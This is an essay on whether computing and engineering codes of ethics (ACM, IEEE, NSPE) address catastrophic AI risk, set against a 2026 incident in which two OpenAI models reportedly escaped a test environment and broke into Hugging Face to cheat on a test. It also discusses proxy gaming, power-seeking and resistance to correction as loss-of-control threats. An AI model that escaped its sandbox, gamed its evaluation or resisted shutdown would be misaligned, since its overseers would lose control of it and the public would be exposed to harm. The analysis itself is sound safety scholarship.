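# Computing and engineering codes of ethics and catastrophic AI risk

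## What are professional codes of ethics, and why ask them about catastrophic AI risk?

A professional code of ethics is a document in which a society of practitioners states the conduct it expects of its members. Doctors, lawyers, engineers, and computing professionals have such codes. The codes of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE, and the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) are especially relevant to people who build artificial intelligence. All three societies ask their members to put the public good, or public safety, above the interests of employers and clients.

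Some researchers warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Advanced AI here means the most capable general systems and the more capable ones their developers aim to build. If these researchers are even partly right, some software developers are in a similar position to an engineer who doubts that a bridge will stand. The engineer's code imposes duties in that situation, but it is less clear whether the codes impose similar duties on the developers.

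### What a code is for

People crossing a bridge cannot check the engineering, so they have to trust the engineers. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* explains professions in terms of this dependence. Members of a profession have knowledge that outsiders lack, so society lets them set and enforce their own standards. In return, they commit to serving some public good beyond what law or ordinary morality requires. That good is health for doctors and the welfare of the public for engineers and computer scientists. A code of ethics puts the commitment in writing.

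The chapter's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the rocket-maker Morton Thiokol, had recommended against the launch because cold weather might keep the booster seals from closing. The Space Center wanted to launch, and Lund's boss told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave in, and the shuttle exploded the next morning with seven people aboard. According to the chapter, Lund gave up his own professional judgement and put the company's interest above the public's. A code gives someone in that position a standard to set against the employer's wishes, but it does not guarantee that they will resist, since Lund was an engineer and still gave in.

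In the booklet that contains its current code, ACM (2018) describes the code as both a contract among professionals and a public statement of their responsibilities. It also warns that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". The drafters had written in Communications of the ACM that a successful code should help members make ethical decisions. Because such a code guides decisions rather than settling every case in advance, it may well apply to a danger that its drafters never listed, though two conscientious readers can disagree about whether it does.

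### Whom the codes bind

The ACM is the world's largest computing society. *New role* (Crick, 2026) reports that it had 103,009 members in the 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States. The society addresses its code to all computing professionals, including students, and to anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". It makes commitment to ethical conduct a condition of membership and can take remedial action against members who break the code, but it has no power over developers who never joined.

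The IEEE is larger, with over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries by its own count, mostly engineers and scientists in electrical, electronic and computing fields. According to IEEE, only individuals can be members, and they agree to abide by its code when they join. An AI company therefore cannot be a member, though its engineers can. The code is written in the first person plural ("We, the members") and reads as a collective promise.

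The NSPE is the society of US engineers who hold, or are working towards, a state licence. A licence is legal permission to practise, and a state board can withdraw it for misconduct, so an engineer who breaks the board's rules can lose their livelihood. The NSPE does not issue licences. The first canon of its code, known as the paramountcy clause, is that engineers "shall hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

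Most people who build AI don't need a licence or membership of a professional society. A laboratory can hire a mathematician or a self-taught programmer who has never read one of these codes to train the most capable systems in the world. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants AI engineering to become a licensed profession like law or medicine. In an interview with Gosier (2026), *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, Sharma says an engineer could then refuse an order as contrary to professional standards without having to resign. Sharma concedes that licensing would be no quick fix, because professions grow out of people who meet, share information and build up norms. AI developers have not yet built an institution for this.

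### Laws, company policies and codes for machines

A professional code of ethics binds only those who have accepted it, whereas a law binds everyone in its jurisdiction and the state can enforce it with fines or prison. The heaviest penalty a professional society can impose is usually expulsion. A code's duties can also go further than the law, or even conflict with it. The ACM expects computing professionals to follow laws and workplace rules unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to, and to accept responsibility if they break one.

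Company policies affect most developers more directly. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, the company assesses and tries to reduce risks from AI capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety at scale. Microsoft also has a code of conduct that sets requirements for customers of its enterprise AI services. Policies like these can be far more specific about AI than any professional society's code, but the company that writes them can also rewrite them. An engineer who thinks a policy is too lax cannot appeal to it against the company. A duty to the public, under a code the employer did not write, could make a difference in that case.

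The phrase "code of conduct" has lately also come to mean a set of rules for how AI models behave. Microsoft AI opened one such code, its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), to public consultation in September. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft plans to use it in developing models from 2027 onwards. Under the code, the company's AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts, and Anthropic has had a document it calls a constitution for its Claude models for years.

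These documents are design specifications for models, even though they use ethical vocabulary. A model cannot join a professional society or lose a licence. If it breaks a rule, its developers have to find out why and retrain it. The ACM, IEEE and NSPE codes cover how those developers should act, including when a model does not meet its specification and the company wants to release it anyway.

### What counts as a catastrophe

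A catastrophic risk is a risk of sudden harm on the scale of a society or the whole world, such as very large numbers of deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe existential catastrophes as those from which humanity could not recover, including permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The Black Death, which by their figure killed about 200 million people, was catastrophic but not existential, because humanity recovered. A permanent dystopia would be existential even if it arrived slowly and caused few deaths.

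The distinction matters for interpreting a professional code. Mass death is plainly a harm to public safety, though much larger than the harms engineers usually deal with. It is less obvious that "the public" includes people who would never be born.

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the ways AI might bring about a catastrophe by cause.

**Misuse.** Someone could deliberately use AI to do great harm, for instance to make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2022 researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. These were designs on a computer, and making the substances is a further, difficult step. The worry is that AI could also help with the later steps, and so put such weapons within reach of many more people.

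Competitive pressure may lead companies and states to deploy unsafe systems because they fear that a rival will do so first, even where everyone would be better off if all held back. This is a problem for any code that addresses individuals, because one engineer's refusal to take part may have no effect on the race.

**Accident.** Large organisations that run complex technology sometimes fail badly, as at Chernobyl. Hendrycks and colleagues also count Challenger as such a failure. An AI developer could leak a dangerous model, let someone steal it, or suppress its staff's concerns. Professional ethics fits this kind of risk most closely, because engineers inside the organisation may see the fault before anyone else can.

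**Loss of human control** could occur if an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and prevents them from correcting it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one route, which they call proxy gaming, where developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system becomes very good at the measure at the expense of the aim. They also discuss systems that seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and systems that appear to be under control when they are not.

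Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against giving catastrophes their own category. They think the field should cover every harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy as much as terrorism or autonomous systems, and that researchers should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. This view seems right, if incomplete. If no sharp line separates these harms, a professional society that already expects its members to avoid harm needs a reason to exclude the largest ones, and an equally good reason to neglect discrimination or privacy in order to address extinction risk.

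### Why the question is practical in 2026

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they described. The leading systems now work as agents, which can pursue a given goal through long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. They did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Gosier recounts that by early October, OpenAI's agents had reportedly also breached an Australian government health portal and tried to get into a US government website. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September.

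The July break-in at a software company looks like proxy gaming on a small scale, since the models pursued a score by means that defeated the purpose of the test. It was not a catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of extinction, but it gives working engineers one less reason to dismiss loss of control as too speculative to consider. Sharma, who published an article on a licensed profession in 2025, had thought of "rogue AI" as a long-term possibility and told Gosier, "I did not really expect it to be this soon."

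AI companies have also changed how they talk about the risk. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to deliberately slow improvements in their models' capabilities, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the appeal. Microsoft's draft forecasts that AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes it as calling control of AI "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". Companies have reasons to talk up the power of what they sell, so these statements are weak evidence of how large the danger is, but they make it hard for an engineer at one of these firms to claim never to have heard of the risk.

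### Three separate questions

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that a model has reached systems outside its test environment. Her manager tells her to log it as a minor fault and keep the release on schedule. She suspects that a more capable successor could do something far worse, though she cannot quantify the probability.

Whether a professional's code of ethics covers her concern about catastrophic AI risk is a matter of interpretation. The codes use broad terms such as "harm", "risk" and "public", and it is hard to tell whether those terms apply to an event that has never happened and whose probability experts dispute. A reader can examine this question without knowing whether anyone obeys the code.

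Whether the duty binds her in practice depends on her circumstances. She may not belong to a professional society. If she does, the society may never hear of the case, and she may reasonably fear her manager more than an ethics committee. Clear wording therefore doesn't guarantee that a clause will affect what she does, and even a vague clause could influence her if her colleagues took it seriously.

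The third question is whether the societies should change their codes, which the answers to the other two don't settle. Even if the present wording covers her case, an explicit clause might help, because she could point to it in an argument with her manager instead of having to defend an interpretation. If hardly anyone follows the codes, new wording would achieve little by itself, and the societies would do better to work on who is bound by the codes and what happens to those who break them.

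## Does the ACM Code of Ethics cover catastrophic AI risk?

The ACM Code does not mention catastrophe or extinction, so the answer depends on how broadly its general terms apply. Suppose a team at an AI company is about to train its largest model. The team expects the model to outperform its predecessor at almost everything, but cannot predict which dangerous abilities will come with the useful ones. The model might be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon or break out of its closed test environment. The team will not find out until after training, and even then it may miss some of these abilities.

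The Code consists of a preamble and 25 principles, each with guidance. ACM wants members to read the principles together, because reading one alone often gives an incomplete answer. The preamble and six of the principles apply directly to this team.

### The clauses that apply

The preamble makes the public good "the paramount consideration" when a member has to weigh several principles. If the company wants to start training early to keep up with a rival, its interest ranks below the public's. But the company could argue that the model will help to find new medicines, which is also a public good. The preamble doesn't rank the public's safety above other public benefits, so the team still has to weigh one against the other, and the Code offers no method for doing so.

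Under Principle 1.1, all people are stakeholders in computing, and members should aim to minimise its negative consequences, including threats to health and safety. A catastrophe would clearly be such a threat. The Code never refers to future generations, so it is less clear whether "all people" includes those who don't exist yet. The closest provisions are duties in the same principle to promote environmental sustainability and to give more weight to the needs of less advantaged groups. A reader could infer a duty to future people from these, but the inference would rest mostly on the reader's own interpretation.

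Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", defines harm broadly as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", which would include millions of deaths. Its explicitly non-exhaustive list of examples covers injury, the destruction or disclosure of information, and damage to property, reputation and the environment.

The duties attached to this definition fit a catastrophe less well. People who cause harm unintentionally have to undo or mitigate it as much as possible. That makes sense for a corrupted database, but nobody can undo an extinction, so only the preventive part of the principle is any use to the team. Its members should consider the potential impacts on everyone affected, follow generally accepted best practices unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to, and carefully analyse the "emergent properties of systems". An emergent property is one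 that appears in a whole system although nobody designed it into the parts, and the unforeseen abilities of a large model are a good example. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise lists emergent properties, with discrimination and privacy, among the AI issues that the Code explicitly addresses. (The principle also includes a duty to report risks, which raises problems of its own.)

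Principle 2.5 comes closest to describing the team's situation. It says members should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers have to reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* highlighted this sentence when the Code was new. The sentence is the Code's strongest statement about unpredictable technology, but it still allows a team to deploy such a system if the team keeps reassessing the risks.

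Principle 2.9, on security, says developers should protect their systems against accidental and intentional misuse. For this team, that would include a thief copying the model or a user getting it to help with a weapon. The guidance concludes that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system".

The other two principles come from the Code's leadership section, though they apply to every member. Principle 3.1 makes the public good the central concern of all professional computing work, and members should consider it explicitly at each stage from research to disposal. Training a model therefore falls within the Code, even if the company never releases it. Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of the infrastructure of society. If appropriate standards of care do not exist for such systems, computing professionals "have a duty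 to ensure they are developed".

### Where the text runs out

The Code does not set a level of risk at which the team has to stop. It refers to risks that "might result in harm" and to "major risk", but it does not specify whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster counts, or how that compares with a one-in-ten chance of a serious data leak. Principle 2.5 does not set a threshold either. A team could reassess its model every week, find the danger growing, and still comply with the letter of the principle's sentence on reassessment. It would have to look to Principle 1.2 and the preamble for a reason to stop. The Code also has no clause that treats irreversible harm differently from harm that can be repaired, although the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to take a risk.

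Timing is a bigger difficulty. The Code's only outright stop for unpredictable systems applies to deployment, which it doesn't define. Principle 3.1 lists deployment separately from research, implementation and testing, so the term probably means putting a system into service. That might include giving a new model to the company's own engineers as a working tool, but it wouldn't include training or testing the model. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. Principle 2.9 could stop a project earlier, because a team "implements" a system by building it, but it applies only to harm that is predictable or unavoidable. The Code therefore allows an early stop when developers can foresee the danger but only a late one when they can't, which is the wrong way round for a model that could do damage before its release.

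The advice to follow generally accepted best practices only helps if such practices exist. A developer handling passwords can look them up, but the team in the example has only its own company's policy, which the company can rewrite, and perhaps the policies of a few competitors. Principle 3.7 could fill this gap because it obliges professionals to see that missing standards get written. However, this duty applies to systems that have become integrated into the infrastructure of society. A model still in training is not part of that infrastructure, though its predecessors may be.

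### How the wording changed between 1992 and 2018

Some of these gaps were already in the previous version of the Code, which ACM adopted in October 1992. By 2016 its ethics committee was often answering questions about artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics, according to *Making a Positive Impact*, the Communications of the ACM article that introduced the first draft of a new version. Two more drafts followed before the ACM Council adopted the final text in June 2018. The main changes that affect catastrophic risk were these:

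| Subject | 1992 | Drafts, 2016–2018 | Final text, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the public good | No clause | First "a primary consideration", then "the primary consideration" | "the primary consideration" |
| Likelihood of harm (1.2) | Often necessary to project "the likelihood of any serious harm" | First draft: assess social consequences; later drafts: nothing | Nothing |
| Examples of harm (1.2) | Mostly loss of information or property | Second draft included "unjustified death" | "physical or mental injury" instead of death |
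| Unpredictable systems (2.5) | No clause | Second draft: care with "self-changing systems", reassessed as the system "develops" | Care with "machine learning systems", reassessed as the system "evolves in use" |
| Missing standards of care (3.7) | No clause | First draft: "there may be a duty to develop one" | "a duty to ensure they are developed" |

Overall, the revision made the Code much more relevant to AI. The 1992 version had no equivalent of the sentence about deployment and did not state that the public good takes priority. Two late additions also help. The final Principle 3.1, unlike the version in the third draft, includes research among the activities in which members should consider the public good. Under the final Principle 1.3, on honesty, members should disclose a system's "capabilities" to the appropriate parties, as well as its limitations and problems. Disclosing capabilities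 could be the principle's most important requirement for a model with dangerous abilities.

The losses are smaller, but they matter for catastrophic AI risk. Members who followed the 1992 Code would often have had to estimate how likely serious harm was, which is the question the team most needs to ask. Replacing "develops" with "evolves in use" in Principle 2.5 seems to have moved the reassessment from during development to after release. ACM's annotated comparison of the second and third drafts explains several other changes but not this one, so the change may have been only stylistic. The first draft of Principle 3.7 covered systems that "have or may become" an important part of society's infrastructure, but later versions cover only systems that do become one.

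Some obligations also became weaker or stronger between the third draft and the final Code. The third draft used "must" three times and "should" 76 times, by the drafters' count in *ACM Code of Ethics* (Communications of the ACM). They preferred "should" because principles can conflict, and a member bound by two conflicting "musts" would have to break the Code. The final preamble dropped one of the three "musts", which required professionals always to support the public good. But the final Principle 2.5 says that members "must" report issues that might result in major risk, where the draft said "should".

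### Does Principle 1.2 excuse too much?

The third draft also added a sentence saying that when harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that it is ethically justified. Some respondents had complained that the earlier wording did not suit military and police work. According to a footnote in ACM's comparison, the addition clarifies that members may work in the defence industry. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, argues that as a result, a principle against harm now condones it far too broadly.

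The draft code obliged developers to minimise unintended harm but not intended harm. Becker illustrates this flaw with a team choosing whether to end a war with a bomb that disables electronic equipment or with a hydrogen bomb. Under the draft, the team had no duty to choose the less destructive one. ACM corrected this in the final version, which requires developers to minimise all harm. Becker had criticised the draft on Twitter in June 2018 but could not tell whether that had prompted the correction.

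Two other complaints still apply to the final text. Becker wants an explicit rule of proportionality, under which developers could justify a harm only by a good that outweighs it. Becker also objects that the people responsible for the harm decide whether it is justified, whereas a university researcher planning a risky study on human subjects needs approval from an independent ethics board.

The complaint about proportionality seems the weaker of the two, at least for deliberate harm, because it would be odd to call a harm ethically justified if it far outweighed the good it did. A case study in ACM's booklet supports this reading. In it, security firms and government bodies write a worm to destroy malicious services on the network of a web host that has refused to remove them. The analysis defends the worm because the services are clearly harmful and other approaches have failed, and it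 calls for extra precautions to protect the host's innocent customers. That is a fairly demanding standard of justification. But the people who wrote the worm also decided that it was justified, so Becker's complaint about self-approval stands. Becker also claims that Principle 1.2 is unethical by the Code's own standards, because under Principle 2.3 members should challenge rules that lack a moral basis or cause recognisable harm. This goes too far, since a vague permission does not by itself cause harm and the preamble limits how members may use it.

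The problem is different for AI, because the team in the example intends no harm but goes ahead knowing there is some chance of a disaster. The Code distinguishes intended from unintended harm but has no separate rule for a risk that someone foresees and accepts. Under the principle of double effect, an old idea in ethics that Becker draws on, a person may cause a foreseen but unintended harm only if the good they aim at outweighs it. Adding this proportionality test to Principle 1.2 could therefore improve decisions about training AI more than decisions about weapons. Outside approval would also help, because a company that hopes to profit from a model is badly placed to judge the danger to everyone else.

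ACM has since partly adopted both ideas in a separate document. In *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) set out nine principles for ACM's technology policy office and describe them as consistent with the Code. Under these principles, designers should confirm that a system's risks are proportional to the problem it addresses, and systems with a critical impact on life and well-being should be independently verified. The statement mainly addresses bias and error in decisions about things like jobs, credit and health care. It does not cover catastrophes, and as a policy statement it does not amend the Code.

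### Applications of the Code to AI

The other four case studies in the booklet are also about limited harms. In one, a team's technical leader abuses his colleagues. In another, a company named Corazón sells a heart-monitoring implant, and a researcher shows that an attacker standing close to a patient could force the device to reset. The researcher and the company conclude that the risk of harm is "negligible", given the device's limited capabilities. The analysis praises the company's openness to outside testing but acknowledges that there is not enough evidence to determine the scope of the risk. Because the worst outcome they consider is minor, nobody in the case has to decide what to do about a small chance of severe harm.

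A case about medical data is more useful to the AI team. Quinn has built a tool that links anonymous genetic records with diagnoses and social media posts, and wants to publish its source code so that other experts can check it. According to the analysis, which cites Principle 2.5, publication would create unpredictable risks of exposing the people in the data. The analysis advises against public release and suggests sharing the code on request, under restrictions. The same reasoning would apply to publishing a model whose misuse nobody can foresee, but it would not settle whether the team should train the model.

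The only case about machine learning concerns an internet filter for schools and libraries. Activists feed it false reports until it blocks pages about vaccination and climate change. According to the analysis, the developers should have taken extraordinary care and must now correct the fault. They learn of the harm from complaints and then repair it, which might not be possible in a catastrophe.

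The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society of AI researchers, adopted its own code in January 2019. It adapted ACM's code by replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". It also adjusted some wording on privacy and named suspension and expulsion as possible penalties, but added nothing on catastrophe, loss of control or the training of risky models. AAAI kept ACM's call for "extraordinary care" with machine learning, which is a special precaution in computing generally but would cover nearly everything many AI researchers do.

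Practitioners have applied the Code to language models but have not addressed catastrophic risk. In *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, Lee (2026) applies Principles 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. Lee doubts that the leading AI companies all contribute to human well-being as 1.1 requires. On harm (1.2), Lee suggests that AI has greatly strengthened cyberattackers but helped defenders less, and that coding assistants' destruction of companies' data was foreseeable. Lee connects Principle 1.5, on respect for creative work, to the disputes over copyright. Lee invites readers to apply the other principles and does not discuss 2.5.

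Lee thinks critics overstate AI's environmental harm, but says that if companies are neglecting sustainability, the remedy might be to make them adopt a plan, perhaps with a moratorium until they do. An ACM member could make the same argument about larger safety risks and propose that the team hold off training until it has a credible way to detect dangerous abilities. The Code neither forbids nor requires this.

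The Code is now eight years old, and ACM does not appear to have announced another revision. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics would recommend one, and it also offers interpretations of the existing text. The committee does not seem to have issued an official interpretation for advanced AI or for catastrophic risk. ACM lists among the committee's activities a conference presentation by two of the Code's drafters, *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics* (Gotterbarn and Wolf, 2024), which, as its title suggests, is about responsibility for AI in general.

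### A broad and a narrow reading

A member who reads the Code broadly would say that it covers catastrophes because words like "harm" and "public" apply at any scale. A member who reads it narrowly would say that the meaning of these words depends on their context. The examples of harm are injuries, leaks and damaged property, the case studies have identifiable victims, and the duty to undo or mitigate harm assumes that someone survives to do so. When the drafters described members' worries in Communications of the ACM, they mentioned bullying on social media, cyber security and autonomous machines that make ethically significant decisions. On this view, the drafters were writing about bounded harms, and the Code does not cover human extinction.

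The drafting record supports the broad reading. Many commenters asked for precise definitions of "harm" and "public good", and the task force refused. It explained in Communications of the ACM that society and its values change, and that professionals should be able to work out what such terms mean through their own ethical reflection. It also declined to add principles on artificial intelligence, because members could derive their duties from the general ones. For example, it said that under Principle 2.5 people working in AI should analyse in advance the potential future impacts of "self-mutating code", meaning programs that rewrite themselves. The Communications of the ACM article on the third draft reports that the task force chose wording to cover technologies that did not yet exist, and wanted the Code to address systems "that are opaque even to their developers". The task force used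 "the public" to mean all affected people.

The drafters probably didn't have extinction in mind, but they wrote the Code to cover more than the harms they were thinking of. It would be strange if a member had to take care over a leaked database but not over a million deaths. A drawback of the broad reading is that if every conceivable harm counts equally, the Code doesn't help members decide which ones deserve attention. The narrow reading is also right that the specific duties, such as correcting faults and reassessing a system in use, suit harms that people can observe and repair.

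Under the Code, the team in the example must therefore look for dangerous abilities with extraordinary care, tell the appropriate parties what they find, and keep the model out of service unless they can keep reassessing its risks. Members may also decline the work, since Principle 2.6 leaves that decision to their ethical judgement. But two members could both follow the Code conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions about whether to start the training run.

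## Do the IEEE's code and AI guidance cover catastrophic risk?

The IEEE Code would not settle the question either for an IEEE member on the team with the large training run. It is much shorter than ACM's and has no principle on machine learning or unpredictable systems. It has committed members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" only since November 2017. The IEEE's guidance on AI, *Ethically Aligned Design*, is far more specific. Its first two drafts had a chapter on advanced AI that dealt directly with loss of control, but the finished edition does not include it.

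### How public safety became paramount

IEEE's 1990 code had members "accept responsibility in making engineering decisions consistent with" the public's safety, health and welfare. The version IEEE (2013) approved dropped "engineering" and so covered decisions of any kind. Neither version had a rule for conflicts between safety and the schedule, so a member could judge a release reasonably safe, call it consistent with public safety, and decide the rest by the schedule. In 2017, IEEE adopted wording that other engineering societies already used, which puts the public first. But it doesn't rank safety above health or welfare, so a company could still weigh a model's medical benefits against its dangers, as it could under the ACM Code.

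The 2017 revision also brought AI into the code, in a different clause. Members had previously promised to improve the understanding of technology and its "potential consequences". They now promise to help individuals and society understand the capabilities and societal implications of new technologies, "including intelligent systems". This is a duty to explain AI, and it doesn't require special care from the people who build it. Like ACM's rule on disclosing capabilities, it could still matter for a model with dangerous abilities. Another clause requires members to be honest and realistic in their claims and estimates. An engineer would break it by assuring the public, without data, that a model was harmless, or by announcing that it was certain to kill everyone.

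Volunteers led the revision through a temporary committee on ethics programmes. They asked members to comment on a draft, took the proposal to two meetings of the Board of Directors, and won a unanimous vote. Interest in the ethics of AI was growing outside the IEEE, which had recently set up its own bodies to consider ethical issues. Members of the IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology had also campaigned for a more effective code for many years.

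Another group of volunteers wanted the IEEE to help members who tried to follow the code. According to *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, the group's founder discovered in 2015 that the IEEE's ethics committee was not allowed to give members advice or support. He campaigned for two and a half years, and the Board restored both at the same November 2017 meeting. It is unclear how much changed in practice. Elden wrote in *IEEE Ethics* that the "dark period" without ethics support was still going on more than 20 years after it began.

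The next revision, in June 2020, added commitments to protect privacy and not to harass anyone. The Institute (2021), the IEEE's member magazine, explained that the IEEE had not re-examined its policies in many years and wanted the profession to welcome everyone who contributes to it. The revision added nothing about dangerous AI, but members now promise not to retaliate against people who report a violation of the code. This could protect an engineer whose manager is a member.

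Any further change would need broad agreement. According to the rules that IEEE IST, an IEEE conference, reproduces on its website, the IEEE must publish a proposal and invite comments at least three months before its directors vote. All major IEEE boards must have a chance to discuss the proposal, and two-thirds of the directors present must vote for it. *Revising the ASEE Code of Ethics*, by Bates, Jones and colleagues, describes this process as highly procedural and public, whereas the mechanical engineers' society, ASME, leaves revisions largely to its board.

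### The chapter on advanced AI

Committees with more than a hundred members in total wrote the first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). One committee wrote a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for future highly capable AI systems, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The chapter never uses the words "catastrophe" or "extinction", but the committee warned that small defects in a sufficiently capable system could have a very large impact.

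It began with the danger of unintended behaviour, which grows with a system's capability. If developers specify a goal slightly wrongly, a strong system may do far more damage than a weak one. For example, the committee said, a system might take control of its reward signal, fail in conditions unlike those it trained in, or try something destructive to learn from the result. The committee also cited the argument that capable systems will gather resources and protect themselves unless their goals explicitly discourage it.

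The committee recommended that developers put significantly more effort into safety as capabilities grow. Developers should contribute to research on known safety problems, make their systems' reasoning understandable to operators, and build secure environments for testing. Systems should fail gracefully under unexpected conditions, including a sudden gain in their own capability. They should also be corrigible, meaning they let operators shut them down or modify them, and help if doing so is difficult.

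The second issue was that developers may find it hard to add safety later. The committee compared this with the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This saved memory but made programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, where data spills past the space set aside for it in a way attackers can exploit. Decades later, these overflows were still one of the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability.

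AI developers should therefore choose methods that make a system "safe by design", meaning that it would be safe even without extra precautions. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is not safe by design, even if restrictions prevent it from doing so. The committee also wanted developers to use closed environments and monitoring, but only as a backup. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this advice. OpenAI's two models got out of their closed environment, and their training did not stop them from attacking Hugging Face.

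Third, the committee expected researchers to face increasingly complex ethical and safety problems, and to be too optimistic about their own work. It recommended review boards of impartial experts, who would follow a project from the start. The board and the researchers would agree in advance which events should trigger a special review, such as a system greatly outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. This would help the team with the training run more than anything in the ACM Code, because a review could come well before deployment.

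The committee also advised researchers to pursue designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This is sensible engineering, but it exposes a weakness of professional ethics, because a code works only through the conduct of the people who follow it.

The last issue was the scale of the possible change, which the committee compared to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The committee wanted researchers to share safety work openly, even between competitors. Researchers who thought their own laboratory was falling behind best safety practice should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retribution. The committee also endorsed a norm from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

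The second draft, from December 2017, kept the chapter and its four issues with small wording changes, according to the outline in Explore AI Ethics' *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017). The draft also called on professional societies to review and possibly revise their codes of ethics, but only with regard to autonomous weapons. In 2016 the committee on weapons had complained of "significant loopholes" in such codes, because societies did not hold the systems their members build to the same standards as the members themselves. The 2016 chapter on advanced AI did not ask for changes to the codes.

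### Objections from the public

IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* contains the public's comments on the second draft, posted as the IEEE received them. Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, thought the advice to design for safety from the start was good in theory, but wrote that companies often fail to follow such advice even for existing automated systems. He said the cause is often managers, who cite cost and schedule, rather than engineers. He wanted laws or economic measures that would make companies pay for accidents. His objection seems strong, because the committee had addressed its advice mainly to research teams, who may not control the budget or the release date. It suggests that engineers could accept all of the advice and still be unable to carry it out, though it doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

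Vlad also doubted that people could always understand advanced systems. A main reason to build them is to solve problems too complex for humans, and the solutions may be just as hard to understand. He was commenting on other chapters, but the point applies equally to the AGI committee's goal of understandable reasoning. If he is right, developers will find this goal hardest to meet with the most advanced systems, where it matters most.

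Other commenters disagreed about oversight. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, listed industries from banking to tobacco where he thought self-regulation had failed, and asked the IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, wanted to empower individuals instead of creating more watchdogs. She also asked the IEEE to stop using images of robots taking over, arguing that experience with sustainability had shown that fear-mongering does not work. That may be good advice about pictures, but it does not justify leaving out a technical discussion of how people could lose control of a system.

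### The 2019 edition and later work

The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, has eleven chapters, none of them about AGI or superintelligence. According to the acknowledgements, IEEE could not include the committee's chapter on these subjects, or the chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality, "for timing reasons". The committees were still working on all three, and IEEE might publish them later, in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere, once it had reviewed and accepted them. This explanation does not suggest that IEEE had rejected the AGI chapter's arguments.

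Some of its concerns remain in a more general form. Under the edition's general principles, developers should provide evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose, and specify the knowledge and skill needed to operate it safely. They should also guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of systems "in operation". This is broad enough to include a catastrophe but, like the stop in the ACM Code, leaves out harm during training or testing. The summary of the law chapter proposes that governments and industry identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines, and ensure effective human control over them. The executive summary omits the earlier advice on corrigibility and review boards.

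*Ethically Aligned Design* also inspired the P7000 series of technical standards, according to IEEE's summary of the second draft. The series began with projects on ethical design, transparency and data privacy. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reprinted the announcement of three more, including one on fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous systems. That project is relevant to loss of control, though Vlad pointed out in his comments that shutting a system down isn't always safe. An aircraft's flight management system, for example, has to keep working in some reduced form.

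In September 2023 IEEE approved a project for a recommended practice on AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility throughout the life cycle of AI applications. IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme that lets organisations show they meet its ethical criteria for AI.

The group that produced *Ethically Aligned Design* now works as the Global Initiative 2.0. On the initiative's web page, IEEE promises a "Safety First Principle", work on standards for generative AI and a community of "AI Safety Champions". Disinformation is the only specific harm IEEE singles out there for immediate attention. The page doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence, catastrophe or the missing chapter, although more specialised IEEE groups may have addressed these subjects elsewhere.

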